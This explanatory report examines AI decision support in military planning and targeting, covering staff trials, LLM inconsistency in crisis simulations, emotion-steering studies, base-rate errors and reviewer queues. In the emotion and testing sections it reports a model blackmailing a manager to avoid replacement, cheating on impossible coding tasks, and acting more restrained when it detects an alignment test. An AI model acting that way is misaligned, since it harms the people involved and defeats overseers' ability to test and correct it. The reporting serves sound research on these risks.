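Army and Marine planners have tried AI on work that takes hours or days. At the US Army Command and General Staff College, 14 students analysed a mission by the usual method while two others built AI agents to do the same job. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the larger team took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours, and the smaller team took about two hours, or roughly 4 person-hours, including an hour to set up the agents.

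However, the article rates the AI briefing at only 60% equivalence to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. The agents also left out risk assessments because their instructions had not asked for them. The article judges the AI's problem and mission statements clearer than the students', but the equivalence score can't reflect this because it counts the human product as 100%. The agents ran on models comparable to GPT-4.1, from early 2025, so the problem with graphics may not apply to newer models. This was a single comparison, and an instructor and a student at the college wrote the article.

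Officers at a staff college also used AI to wargame their plans turn by turn against an enemy. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that two AI-assisted groups completed a combined nine turns in under three hours, while groups without AI completed one or two each. The assisted groups therefore averaged four or five turns each, at least twice as many as the others. The article treats the nine turns as equivalent to 900 because the software ran hundreds of random variations within each one. But the variations all used the same model of the battle, so they could not correct any errors in that model.

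In a more realistic test, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI during an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana and produced three full operations orders in about 23 hours each. Three of its captains, writing for the Modern War Institute, say this is significantly faster than most brigades manage there, but they had no comparison group. In one case, the lead planner described the operation aloud for 20 minutes while other officers added details, and half an hour later a tool had turned the transcript into a draft order.

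The drafts contained wrong unit names, invented control measures, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors because they did not trust the output until they had checked it. The captains can count only the errors that someone noticed. They warn that any one of these errors could have caused friendly fire or a missed link-up.

The brigade had people, not AI, generate courses of action, a task the Air Force automated in DASH-3. Its planner worked them out at a map with the commander and the operations officer, and the AI turned their ideas into documents. The captains consider this the most important finding of the exercise, but they did not test letting AI generate the courses of action, so it is better read as the considered judgement of experienced users.

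Marine officers made a similar choice without being told to. During four planning exercises in 2024–25, some students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had access to a language model. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, found from surveys and usage data that students used it mostly in the early stages and for subjects outside their own expertise. One artillery officer was keener to consult it when planning logistics than when planning artillery. Students who asked it about their own field often found its answers redundant, and many asked each other instead. This fits DASH-3, where the software did best against people working outside their specialities.

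### From making options to checking them

A tool that writes a plan in seconds may not reduce the staff's workload, because someone has to check the plan. Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but then ask those people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. Automation also tends to remove the easy parts of a job, which can make the remaining parts harder.

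Bainbridge's argument about checking is especially relevant to DASH. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot follow each step in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But the organisation may have bought the computer because it did not trust people to make that judgement, in which case, Bainbridge wrote, the supervisor has "an impossible task". She cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer assistance because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

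Checking a military plan can be much easier than inventing one. An officer can see whether an aircraft has enough fuel for a route without having designed the route, and a second program can check fuel, range and timing automatically. It is harder to check whether the plan serves the commander's purpose or leaves out something that nobody entered in the system.

Whether the software saves time depends on how long its options take to check. Suppose an officer needs *m* minutes to write one workable option by hand and *c* minutes to check one from the software, and a share *v* of the software's options are valid. The officer must check 1/*v* options on average to find a valid one, so the software saves time only if *c*/*v* is less than *m*. In DASH-2, people took about 5.3 minutes per option. Each check would therefore have to take less than about 3.7 minutes if 70% of the software's options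 were valid, and less than about 4.8 minutes if 90% were.

The calculation assumes that all the people's own options work, which favors the people, and that the software's mistakes are independent and the officer always notices them, which favors the software. Either way, cutting the machine's time from eight seconds to one would make almost no difference, while clearer displays and better ranking could make a large one.

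Few studies have measured workload directly. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) compared participants with and without an automated aid that took on more of the work as their mental workload rose. With the aid, participants performed better and spent significantly less time at the second-highest of five workload levels. Their average workload did not fall, and the paper suggests one reason is that people used the help to do tasks they had previously skipped. That seems a good outcome, because most of the serious errors in the Navy's baseline experiment were things crews had failed to do.

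*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) found a smaller benefit from software that advised people controlling several drones. On average, operators thought they could manage 7.54 drones with the advice and 6.83 without it, an increase of about 10%. Their estimates may differ from the number they could really manage. The researchers had not expected the software to change mental demand much, partly because its advice gave operators extra tasks.

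*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a Brazilian Air Force trial in which four image analysts wrote a standard report by hand and rated its mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. The researchers have not yet measured the same work with AI, so the trial cannot yet show whether AI reduces workload. U.S. Air Force researchers collected workload data in DASH-2, but the official account gives no figures.

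Bainbridge describes another drawback of automation that a workload questionnaire could easily miss. People who control a process by hand build a picture of its current state, and she notes that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who only supervises lacks that picture when the machine fails, and has also had less practice. Staff officers may similarly learn a plan by making it. If so, the Louisiana brigade had a good reason to keep that part of the work for itself, even if software could have done it faster.

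### Shortening the 72-hour air tasking cycle

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose applying AI to a much larger process, the planning of each day's US air missions. The 72-hour schedule, which runs from the commander's guidance to the first flights, dates from the Vietnam War. Planners lock the target list 36 hours before the flights because a late addition can force changes to aircraft, crews and refuelling throughout the plan. One of them saw this repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A separate process handles urgent targets, but only a few aircraft wait in reserve for it.

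| Stage | Hours before first flights | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives | 72–60 | Outside the proposal |
| Developing and ranking targets | 60–36 | One shared database replaces spreadsheets and slides |
| Choosing weapons and allocating aircraft | 48–18 | People still choose weapons and plan missions; software drafts the overall schedule in minutes |
| Writing and sending orders | 18–12 | Software fills in call signs, frequencies and refuelling times; people review them |

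They estimate that allocation might take a few hours, including review, instead of the current 12 to 18. If "a few" means three, that saves 9 to 15 hours. Automatic drafting of orders could save most of another six. Together, these savings come to roughly 15 to 20 hours, plus any time saved in developing targets, but some stages overlap, so the total may not be a simple sum. They do not commit to a new total, and they say the system they describe does not exist. They compare allocation to parcel delivery, which companies such as FedEx already schedule by algorithm, although parcel companies don't have to plan around air defences.

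The proposal could also prevent some errors. Staffs at different headquarters often keep separate copies of the target list. If one staff moves a building to the no-strike list while another still works from an old copy, aircraft may bomb a place the military has already decided to spare. A single shared list would remove that risk, as long as someone keeps it up to date.

Commanders would have to decide how to use the time they save. In a similar proposal for ammunition supply, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that planners could use the saved time to respond sooner, or to review plans more carefully and explore alternatives. They also warn that leaders who see the software work quickly may cut the people and time available for judgement, even at steps that AI does not speed up. A staff reduced this way would struggle to plan by hand if the software failed.

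## Is a machine free of the errors that fear and stress cause?

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a 2010 paper by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, argues that software might obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers because it does not get frightened, tired or angry. The paper is right about several kinds of error, but it predates large language models, which have their own weaknesses. People with ordinary emotions also still set up and supervise every system.

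### Arkin's argument

Arkin was writing about autonomous weapons, though most of his reasons also apply to decision-support systems. His first reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint cannot tell whether an approaching car is carrying a bomb. He may die if he waits to find out, so he has a strong reason to shoot first. A robot can wait, because its owners lose only a machine if the car explodes. A few years later, Arkin wrote in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that such robots can "assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant".

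A machine also has no anger, frustration or wish for revenge. It need not be prone to the "scenario fulfillment" that Navy doctors suspected on the Vincennes. It can combine data from more sensors than a person can, and it could report crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin asks only that it break the laws of war less often than people do, which would save civilian lives even if it sometimes made terrible mistakes.

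The argument therefore depends on how badly people behave. Arkin relies heavily on a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by damaging property unnecessarily or hitting or kicking someone. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels, and the gap was similar for heavy combat experience and for signs of a mental health problem. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines would not commit to reporting a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

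These are the troops' own answers, so they probably understate the problem. They don't prove that anger causes mistreatment, since heavy fighting could make soldiers angrier and also give them more chances to mistreat people. Even if anger is the cause, calming everyone down would cut mistreatment by at most about half, because the least angry troops still did it at roughly half the rate of the angriest. The survey also covers troops in the field, and staff officers who choose targets on a screen are probably less angry and afraid, which leaves a machine less to improve.

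Arkin was more cautious than many people who repeat his argument. He thought robots could outperform soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, but "not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. His laboratory had tested only a prototype, in simulation.

### Fatigue, forgetting and panic

Machines do lack the most obvious weaknesses of a stressed person. They do not panic when a gun jams or someone shouts. An image-recognition model applies the same calculation to the last picture of a long shift as to the first. Planning software retains the guidance it received that morning, which gave it an advantage over people in the Air Force's DASH-3 trial.

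But a mistake made under stress may also have causes that would affect a machine. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Ranger leader describes a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into the fighting, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

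Twenty hours of combat would impair anyone's judgement. Still, a rested person with the same three reports might well have made the same decision, and so might a machine. Ramos opposes letting AI decide when to fire, but he thinks it could have helped by combining sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. If so, the benefit would have come more from extra evidence than from a lack of fear.

The self-protection argument also weakens when the machine is protecting people. If a computer had controlled the Vincennes's missiles, waiting for more evidence would have endangered the crew just as it did under Captain Rogers. The computer would have felt no fear, but someone would have had to decide beforehand how much danger the crew should accept to avoid shooting down an airliner.

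### Answers that change with the question

Language models have a different problem because they can give different answers to the same question. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They presented five models with a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked for advice to the president, collecting 20 answers in each simulation. They then scored every pair of answers from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated). In a separate check, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08 and changing the meaning produced 0.37, so they took 0.25 or more as a sign that the content differed.

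All five models' answers varied far more than a change of wording could explain. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, the first advised withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now, while the second advised spending $200 million to speed up delivery of automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons. Even when the researchers turned off the random element in how the OpenAI models choose words, rephrasing the question without changing its meaning still produced different answers.

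These models are now obsolete, and the study did not compare them with people. Twenty human advisers would surely disagree with one another too. Varied answers can help a staff that wants a range of options, but they are dangerous if an officer asks once and assumes the model would always give the same answer.

The problem persists in newer models. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put questions about nuclear policy to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected about 380,000 answers. They asked every question five times and shuffled the multiple-choice options each time. On questions about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and on a third of these questions, no option was chosen in more than three of the five runs. The crisis was the same in every run, but the researchers shuffled the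 options and also left the random element on, so the result does not show how much each contributed to the variation.

Wording that would alarm a person also affected some of the models. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often. This looks a little like fear, but the suggestion of a nuclear strike could explain the change by itself.

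Even the language of a question can affect a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave nine models the same history of a conflict between two invented countries and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Models also respond to signs that they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports 12,800 judgements by 20 models on whether to start a war. Half of the prompts included a cue that the model's alignment with human values was being tested. The cue lowered average willingness to start a war by 13.43 points on a 100-point scale, and willingness fell in all 20 models. An armed force that tests a model in an obvious way may therefore find it more restrained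 than it will be in use.

Some of these effects resemble human biases. People tend to gamble more to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found the same tendency in language models. The tendency was weaker in geopolitical scenarios. There, at least, the models of that time did not simply copy human recklessness, since they chose the riskiest option, to escalate, only once in more than 700 decisions.

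### Emotion-like states

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including accounts of what frightened, angry and desperate people say and do. Several research groups have asked whether this training gives the models something like emotion, without claiming that the models feel anything.

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. The model averaged 30.8, which counts as low anxiety in a person. When the researchers put a first-person story of trauma before each question, the average rose to 67.8, and a story labelled "military" produced the highest score, 77.2. Adding a relaxation exercise after the story lowered the average to 44.4.

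The researchers call "anxiety" a metaphor, and even that may overstate the result, because a model that has just read a frightening first-person story may be answering the questionnaire in the narrator's voice. They did not test the model's decisions, and the University of Zurich said in its announcement that the effects on performance in practical uses are not yet known.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and calculated the pattern that distinguished each emotion from the others. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose became more dangerous, even though only the number in the message changed.

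The researchers then strengthened or weakened these patterns while the model worked, to test whether they affect behaviour. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, describes a test in which the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers a manager's affair. An early, unreleased version blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, more "desperate" activity also led to more cheating, sometimes with reasoning that read as composed and methodical.

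This is much better evidence than a questionnaire, because changing the pattern changed what the model did, but it still comes from contrived tests that a company ran on its own model. The effect does not seem limited to Claude, since *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that similar interventions worked in all nine small models tested. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that some emotional signals improved both capability and safety, and that strengthening a signal did not always increase its effect.

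Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity, an important difference from human stress. Its activity mostly reflected the passage it was reading or writing, although emotional context from earlier in a conversation could carry over. A model therefore does not become more tense over a week of night shifts, but an alarming report earlier in the same conversation might influence its next answer.

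In the experiment closest to a targeting task, *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) used a small model to judge from photographs and text whether buildings were unsafe after an earthquake. The model was biased against calling buildings unsafe, so Zhou extracted a "fear" pattern from its responses to unrelated emotional images and added it to the model's internal activity. The test had 65 buildings, of which 37 were actually unsafe.

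| | Without added fear | With added fear |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe buildings correctly flagged | 10 of 37 (27%) | 28 of 37 (76%) |
| Other buildings wrongly flagged | 0 of 28 | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 1.52 | 1.03 |
| Criterion, *c* | 1.35 | −0.16 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which uses separate measures for how well an observer distinguishes two things and how much evidence they need before raising an alarm. The measures are *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *H* is the share of unsafe buildings flagged, *F* is the share of other buildings flagged, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means the observer distinguishes better, and a lower *c* means they need less evidence to raise the alarm.

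Adding a "fear" pattern made the model much more likely to call a building unsafe, but worse at telling unsafe buildings from safe ones. A random disturbance of the same size reduced that ability by a similar amount, so fear may not have caused the decline. An equivalent "happiness" pattern barely changed the number of unsafe buildings the model found.

Flagging earthquake damage more readily may be worth some unnecessary inspections. In a system that looks for military targets, the same shift could put civilian vehicles on a target list. But Zhou added the fear deliberately, to one small model doing a civilian task, and it isn't known whether violent intelligence reports would affect a targeting system similarly.

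None of these emotion experiments tested a military decision. In the studies of inconsistency and wording, models' answers about military crises did change, but only in simulations. Researchers could run a direct test fairly easily by giving a model the same target file many times, after either routine messages or reports of friendly casualties, and comparing its recommendations. The concern applies mainly to language models. A program that only matches aircraft to targets was not trained on human stories and has no obvious way to pick up the emotions in them.

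### How people's emotions get into the system

People set the confidence level at which the software reports a target. Suppose a unit sets its system to flag only objects rated at least 90% likely to be missile launchers. After a missile attack kills several of the unit's soldiers, the commander lowers the figure to 70%. The commander's fear or anger will then affect what the software flags in every image until someone changes the number back.

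Setting the figure in advance is still an advantage, because staff can discuss it with lawyers before anyone is under fire. If changing the setting requires someone else's approval, a frightened operator cannot loosen the standard alone during an attack.

Training data can also reflect past fears. Before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, US ships in the area had rarely challenged a commercial aircraft. A model trained on records of those challenges would have learned to expect military aircraft, much as the crews did, unless its designers had added data on the region's ordinary airline traffic.

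Arkin lists several causes of war crimes other than emotion, including unclear orders, an enemy who is hard to define, and pressure to produce a high body count. Software given a vague order or a quota of targets will carry those faults into its recommendations. When a person has to approve the recommendations, their fear or desire for revenge can still affect the decision.

### Fear, pity and hesitation as restraints

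Removing emotion could also remove some of the reasons people have for not killing. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, count restraint, compassion and mercy among the military virtues. They argue that a targeting system may correctly identify enemy soldiers it can lawfully attack, yet miss a reason why it should not. In their view, a good soldier recognises such reasons through experience and character, using judgement that nobody can fully write down as rules.

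This is a serious objection to Arkin's standard, because a machine could follow the laws of war perfectly and still kill people whom a humane soldier would have spared. Wood and Rebera go further, arguing that AI systems cannot make such judgements at all, which is less convincing. Modern models learn from examples as well as written rules, so a machine might learn when people show mercy even though mercy is hard to codify. It is unclear whether it would do so reliably.

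It's hard to say how often emotion prevents wrongful attacks, because attacks that don't happen rarely leave a record. Arkin himself cites S. L. A. Marshall, who interviewed American soldiers in the Second World War and reported that only 15% had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have disputed Marshall's figures. If they are even roughly right, many soldiers hold back, but fear for their own safety could explain this just as well as pity.

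Zhou summarises laboratory research by Lerner and Keltner in which fear made people more cautious and anger made them more willing to take risks. However, a later large experiment found that emotions carried over from unrelated events did not significantly change people's attitude to risk. For a drone operator thousands of miles away, caution usually means waiting, but for the captain of a ship that may be under attack, it can mean firing.

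Something like hesitation may matter even in software. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the "nervous" pattern in Claude, the model blackmailed the manager more often. Arkin also saw a use for some emotion and proposed giving robots a form of artificial guilt. *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, published by the technology ethics institute IEET, criticises the plan for treating guilt as either present or absent, when people feel it in degrees. Designers could more simply make a machine hold back in doubtful cases by requiring stronger evidence before it recommends an attack.

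### An experiment with Australian cadets

A combination in which AI supplies facts and a person makes the moral choice might have the advantages of both. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested a simple version of this in 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot, using a mouse to control a simulated remote weapon.

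In one set of clips, a stranger holding a rifle or a camera approached a friendly soldier. In the other, the stranger had a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels made to look like an AI system's, and some of those labels were wrong. Under the rules, the cadets could shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent, so each clip had a correct answer.

The labels, whether correct or false, made no statistically significant difference, although the cadets had room to improve. In the first set, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, which means they were shooting at people who posed no threat. Neither kind of label noticeably changed how often they made that error.

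The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, so the cadets may have ignored them altogether. The cadets could also see the stranger for themselves, so they needed less help than an analyst facing a thousand blurred images. With 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Dobos and colleagues rightly conclude that people will not always follow such advice, for better or worse, and that more stressful and ambiguous cases need testing. The cadets played a gunner in a protected shelter, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether AI helps people who are afraid.

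### Which stress errors disappear

Software can remove errors of fatigue, forgetting and panic from the tasks it does itself. This is a substantial benefit, because many mistakes in the Navy's simulators came from overloaded attention and memory.

Language models replace some human inconsistency with a less familiar kind. A commander can often see that an officer is exhausted and have him rest. A model whose answer depends on the order of the options gives no such sign, and in Anthropic's tests even a strong "desperate" pattern did not always show in the text. But staff can ask a model the same question ten times in different words within a few minutes, which would be impractical with a tired officer.

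A machine's remaining errors come from missing evidence, a bad starting assumption or a threshold that someone set in anger. The person who approves the final decision may still be tired and frightened, and faster software can give that person more decisions to make in that state.

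## How does a small error rate become many wrong decisions?

A low error rate can still produce many wrong decisions when real targets are rare among the objects a system examines, when many decisions depend on the same faulty input, or when detections arrive faster than people can check them. Armed forces publish too little data to measure these effects directly, but calculations with invented numbers can illustrate their possible size.

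### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose a detector finds 90% of real targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It scans a million objects, 1,000 of which are real targets. It will flag 900 of the targets, but it will also flag 9,990 of the other 999,000 objects, so only about 8% of its flags will be right.

The reason is the low base rate, which is the share of all observed objects that really are what the system is looking for. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of real targets the detector finds and *f* the share of other objects it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*). The same invented detector does much better where targets are common:

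| Real targets among the objects | Correct flags per million objects | False flags per million objects | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

A single accuracy figure can hide this problem. In the first row, the detector classifies 99% of all objects correctly because it correctly leaves almost all of them unflagged, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

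US planners already reason this way about a possible war with China. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says officials have argued to her that civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone at sea, so the military could accept an algorithm there that detects a vessel without recognising which one it is. The same algorithm would be far more dangerous in a city. The argument is sound if the civilians have left, but the software cannot establish that by itself. If a fishing fleet stays in the area, the planners will have the wrong base rate and trust the algorithm's flags too much.

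Most flags never lead to a strike because people and other sensors filter them first, but the filtering has to be very good. If analysts rejected 95% of the false flags in the first row and kept every real target, about 500 false flags would remain alongside the 900 correct ones, so more than a third of the list would still be wrong. Checking the flags with a second sensor that has the same error rates would produce a more accurate list, with 810 real targets and about 100 false flags, but only if the second sensor's errors are unrelated to the first's.

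A detection can also be correct and still lead to the wrong decision. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes a case from the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the arm of a third. The survivor later said the men had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

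If the survivor is telling the truth, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle. The mistake was to assume that a vehicle near the raid was hostile. A more accurate detector would not have changed the outcome, and without a detector the men might have driven past unnoticed.

### How accurate is Maven?

The public figures for Maven's accuracy are mostly old, and they probably measure different things. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, an algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began in late 2017. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections were incorrect in the early deployment to Somalia.

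Both figures could be right. A model may correctly label most of the people and vehicles in a video and still produce more false flags than true ones, because most of what it examines is trees, rocks and shadows. An "accuracy" figure is therefore of little use without a definition and a base rate.

Other early results were worse. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports, citing Manson's book, that the first models were less than 30% accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. In test results that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. Its success rate fell in places unlike the deserts in much of its training data.

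These numbers are out of date because image recognition has improved a lot since then. CSIS calls Maven's progress since the 2023–24 exercises dramatic, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published newer accuracy figures, so outsiders can't say how much better the current models are.

The military also adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones, but Manson told Bateman that target recognition on these drones had not been successful. The algorithms were trained on a large amount of imagery of Chinese ships and could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, which officials showed to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2025. Manson put much of the lack of success down to late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone, so the results are only partly evidence about the models.

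### Snow, new terrain and decoys

A model's error rate applies only to conditions like those in which it was measured. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead pictures. If it was trained on Houston, it would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks very different. The paper also points out that models for shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Users cannot always see that a model has got worse.

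This happened to Maven early in the war in Ukraine. Manson says the algorithms were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the models overnight, using images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The models then started to find things. The episode is evidence that a new theatre can make a model unreliable and that a well-funded military can repair it quickly, at least when many enemy vehicles are in the open to train on.

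Confidence scores offer limited protection against errors. ARI, a US advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, warns that a targeting algorithm moved to a new environment can assign high confidence to wrong outputs. Raising the required confidence to 90% will not help if the model identifies a snow-covered tractor as a target with a score of 95%.

Enemies also change the conditions on purpose. Camouflage lowers the share of real targets that a detector finds, and decoys raise the number of false flags. Suppose an enemy sets out 1,000 dummy missile launchers that the invented detector flags as often as real ones. This adds only 900 false flags to the 9,990 it already produces. But an analyst can reject a rock or a tractor by looking at the picture, whereas a good dummy looks like a real launcher. If the analysts threw out every ordinary mistake and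 no dummies, half of the 1,800 remaining flags would be dummies. To tell the dummies from real launchers, the analysts would need other evidence, such as heat, radio signals or a record of the object moving.

ARI adds that dependence on AI can become a vulnerability, partly because an opponent could tamper with the examples a model learns from (data poisoning) or feed it inputs designed to confuse it. A trick that fools a model will usually fool every copy of it until someone retrains it, whereas a second human analyst may not fall for what fooled the first.

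### A thousand decisions with one input

A correlated error is a mistake repeated across many decisions because they rely on the same data, model or rule. Suppose a staff makes 1,000 decisions and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 20 decisions will be wrong, and almost always between 10 and 30. The chance that all 1,000 are wrong is practically zero.

Now suppose that all 1,000 decisions depend on a single input with a 2% chance of being wrong. The average is still 20 errors, but there is a 98% chance of none and a 2% chance of 1,000. This system would look perfect in 49 operations out of 50, and a commander with a year of good results might reasonably trust it more than the first system.

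Real systems fall somewhere in between. If ten databases each feed 100 of the decisions, and each database has a 2% chance of a disabling fault, the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. In that case, the staff would make at least 100 wrong decisions.

Maven probably makes correlated errors more likely in one respect, because it has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Merging the systems prevents mistakes in copying data between them, but it may also remove some accidental cross-checks, such as an analyst noticing that two systems disagreed about a building. The loss is smaller if the old systems took their data from the same source.

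Combining many feeds on one map can also reduce error, because a radar and a camera rarely make the same mistake. But three marks are no better evidence than one if they trace back to a single intercepted call or a single old entry. Old entries can be badly wrong. The school in Minab, Iran, that a Tomahawk missile hit in February 2026 had stood inside a naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*.

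Shared errors are at least easier to repair. Engineers can correct a database entry once for everybody, while a commander can't retrain 1,000 analysts overnight. Shared errors also take very little checking to find. If all 1,000 decisions are wrong for the same reason, a proper investigation of any one of them will reveal the error, provided it uses independent information.

The best time to test a model for errors is before it goes into use. Toh and Ayoub (2026) write in *The Business of Military AI* that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its department-wide work on testing major weapons systems and assessing risks to civilians. They are critics of military AI, but supporters also have reason to want thorough testing. An army that replaces many fallible people with copies of one model needs to test that model more thoroughly than it tested any of those people.

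### Reviewers and queues

CSIS cites an anonymous official at the US mapping-intelligence agency who said that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. GZERO Media reported a matching rise to 5,000 targets a day, but this is not independent confirmation because both figures come from Manson's reporting.

US forces strike far fewer than 5,000 targets a day. Kraus reports that in 2022 the XVIII Airborne Corps passed 70 possible targets to Ukraine on some days and 267 on its busiest. In the war with Iran, US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Manson told Hendrix in early April that the total had passed 12,000, which is roughly 300 a day. So the largest demand for review is likely to come earlier, when staff decide which of thousands of candidates deserve attention.

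Suppose 20 reviewers each work 12 hours a day without a break, and each item needs one reviewer. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day. At 1,000 items a day, that allows 14.4 minutes per item, enough to look at recent images and perhaps consult another source. At 5,000 items a day, it allows 2.9 minutes. If policy requires two people to check each item, each person has less than a minute and a half per item.

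Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that items arrive at a steady rate. Detections come in bursts, for example when a satellite passes over or an attack begins, and a queue forms. The simplest mathematical model treats the cell as one fast reviewer, with random arrivals and random review times. If the cell can review *μ* items an hour on average and *λ* arrive, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours. For a cell that can review 60 items an hour:

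| Arrivals per hour | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 5 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes |
| 60 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

Raising arrivals from 54 to 59 an hour, an increase of only 9%, makes the wait six times as long. A cell that is nearly always busy has little spare time to work off a backlog, so some of the backlog from one burst remains when the next arrives. Staff can put urgent items first, but then the others wait longer. If a sighting of a mobile launcher waits an hour for review, the launcher may have left by then, and a family may have parked in its place.

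A staff with a growing queue can add reviewers, discard items unseen or spend less time on each. Spending less time is the easiest option, and it is also the hardest for a commander to notice because every item still has a reviewer's name beside it. Manson describes an artillery targeter who had been sceptical of Maven but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea of why the machine had flagged each object. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a September hearing in Washington on this concern.

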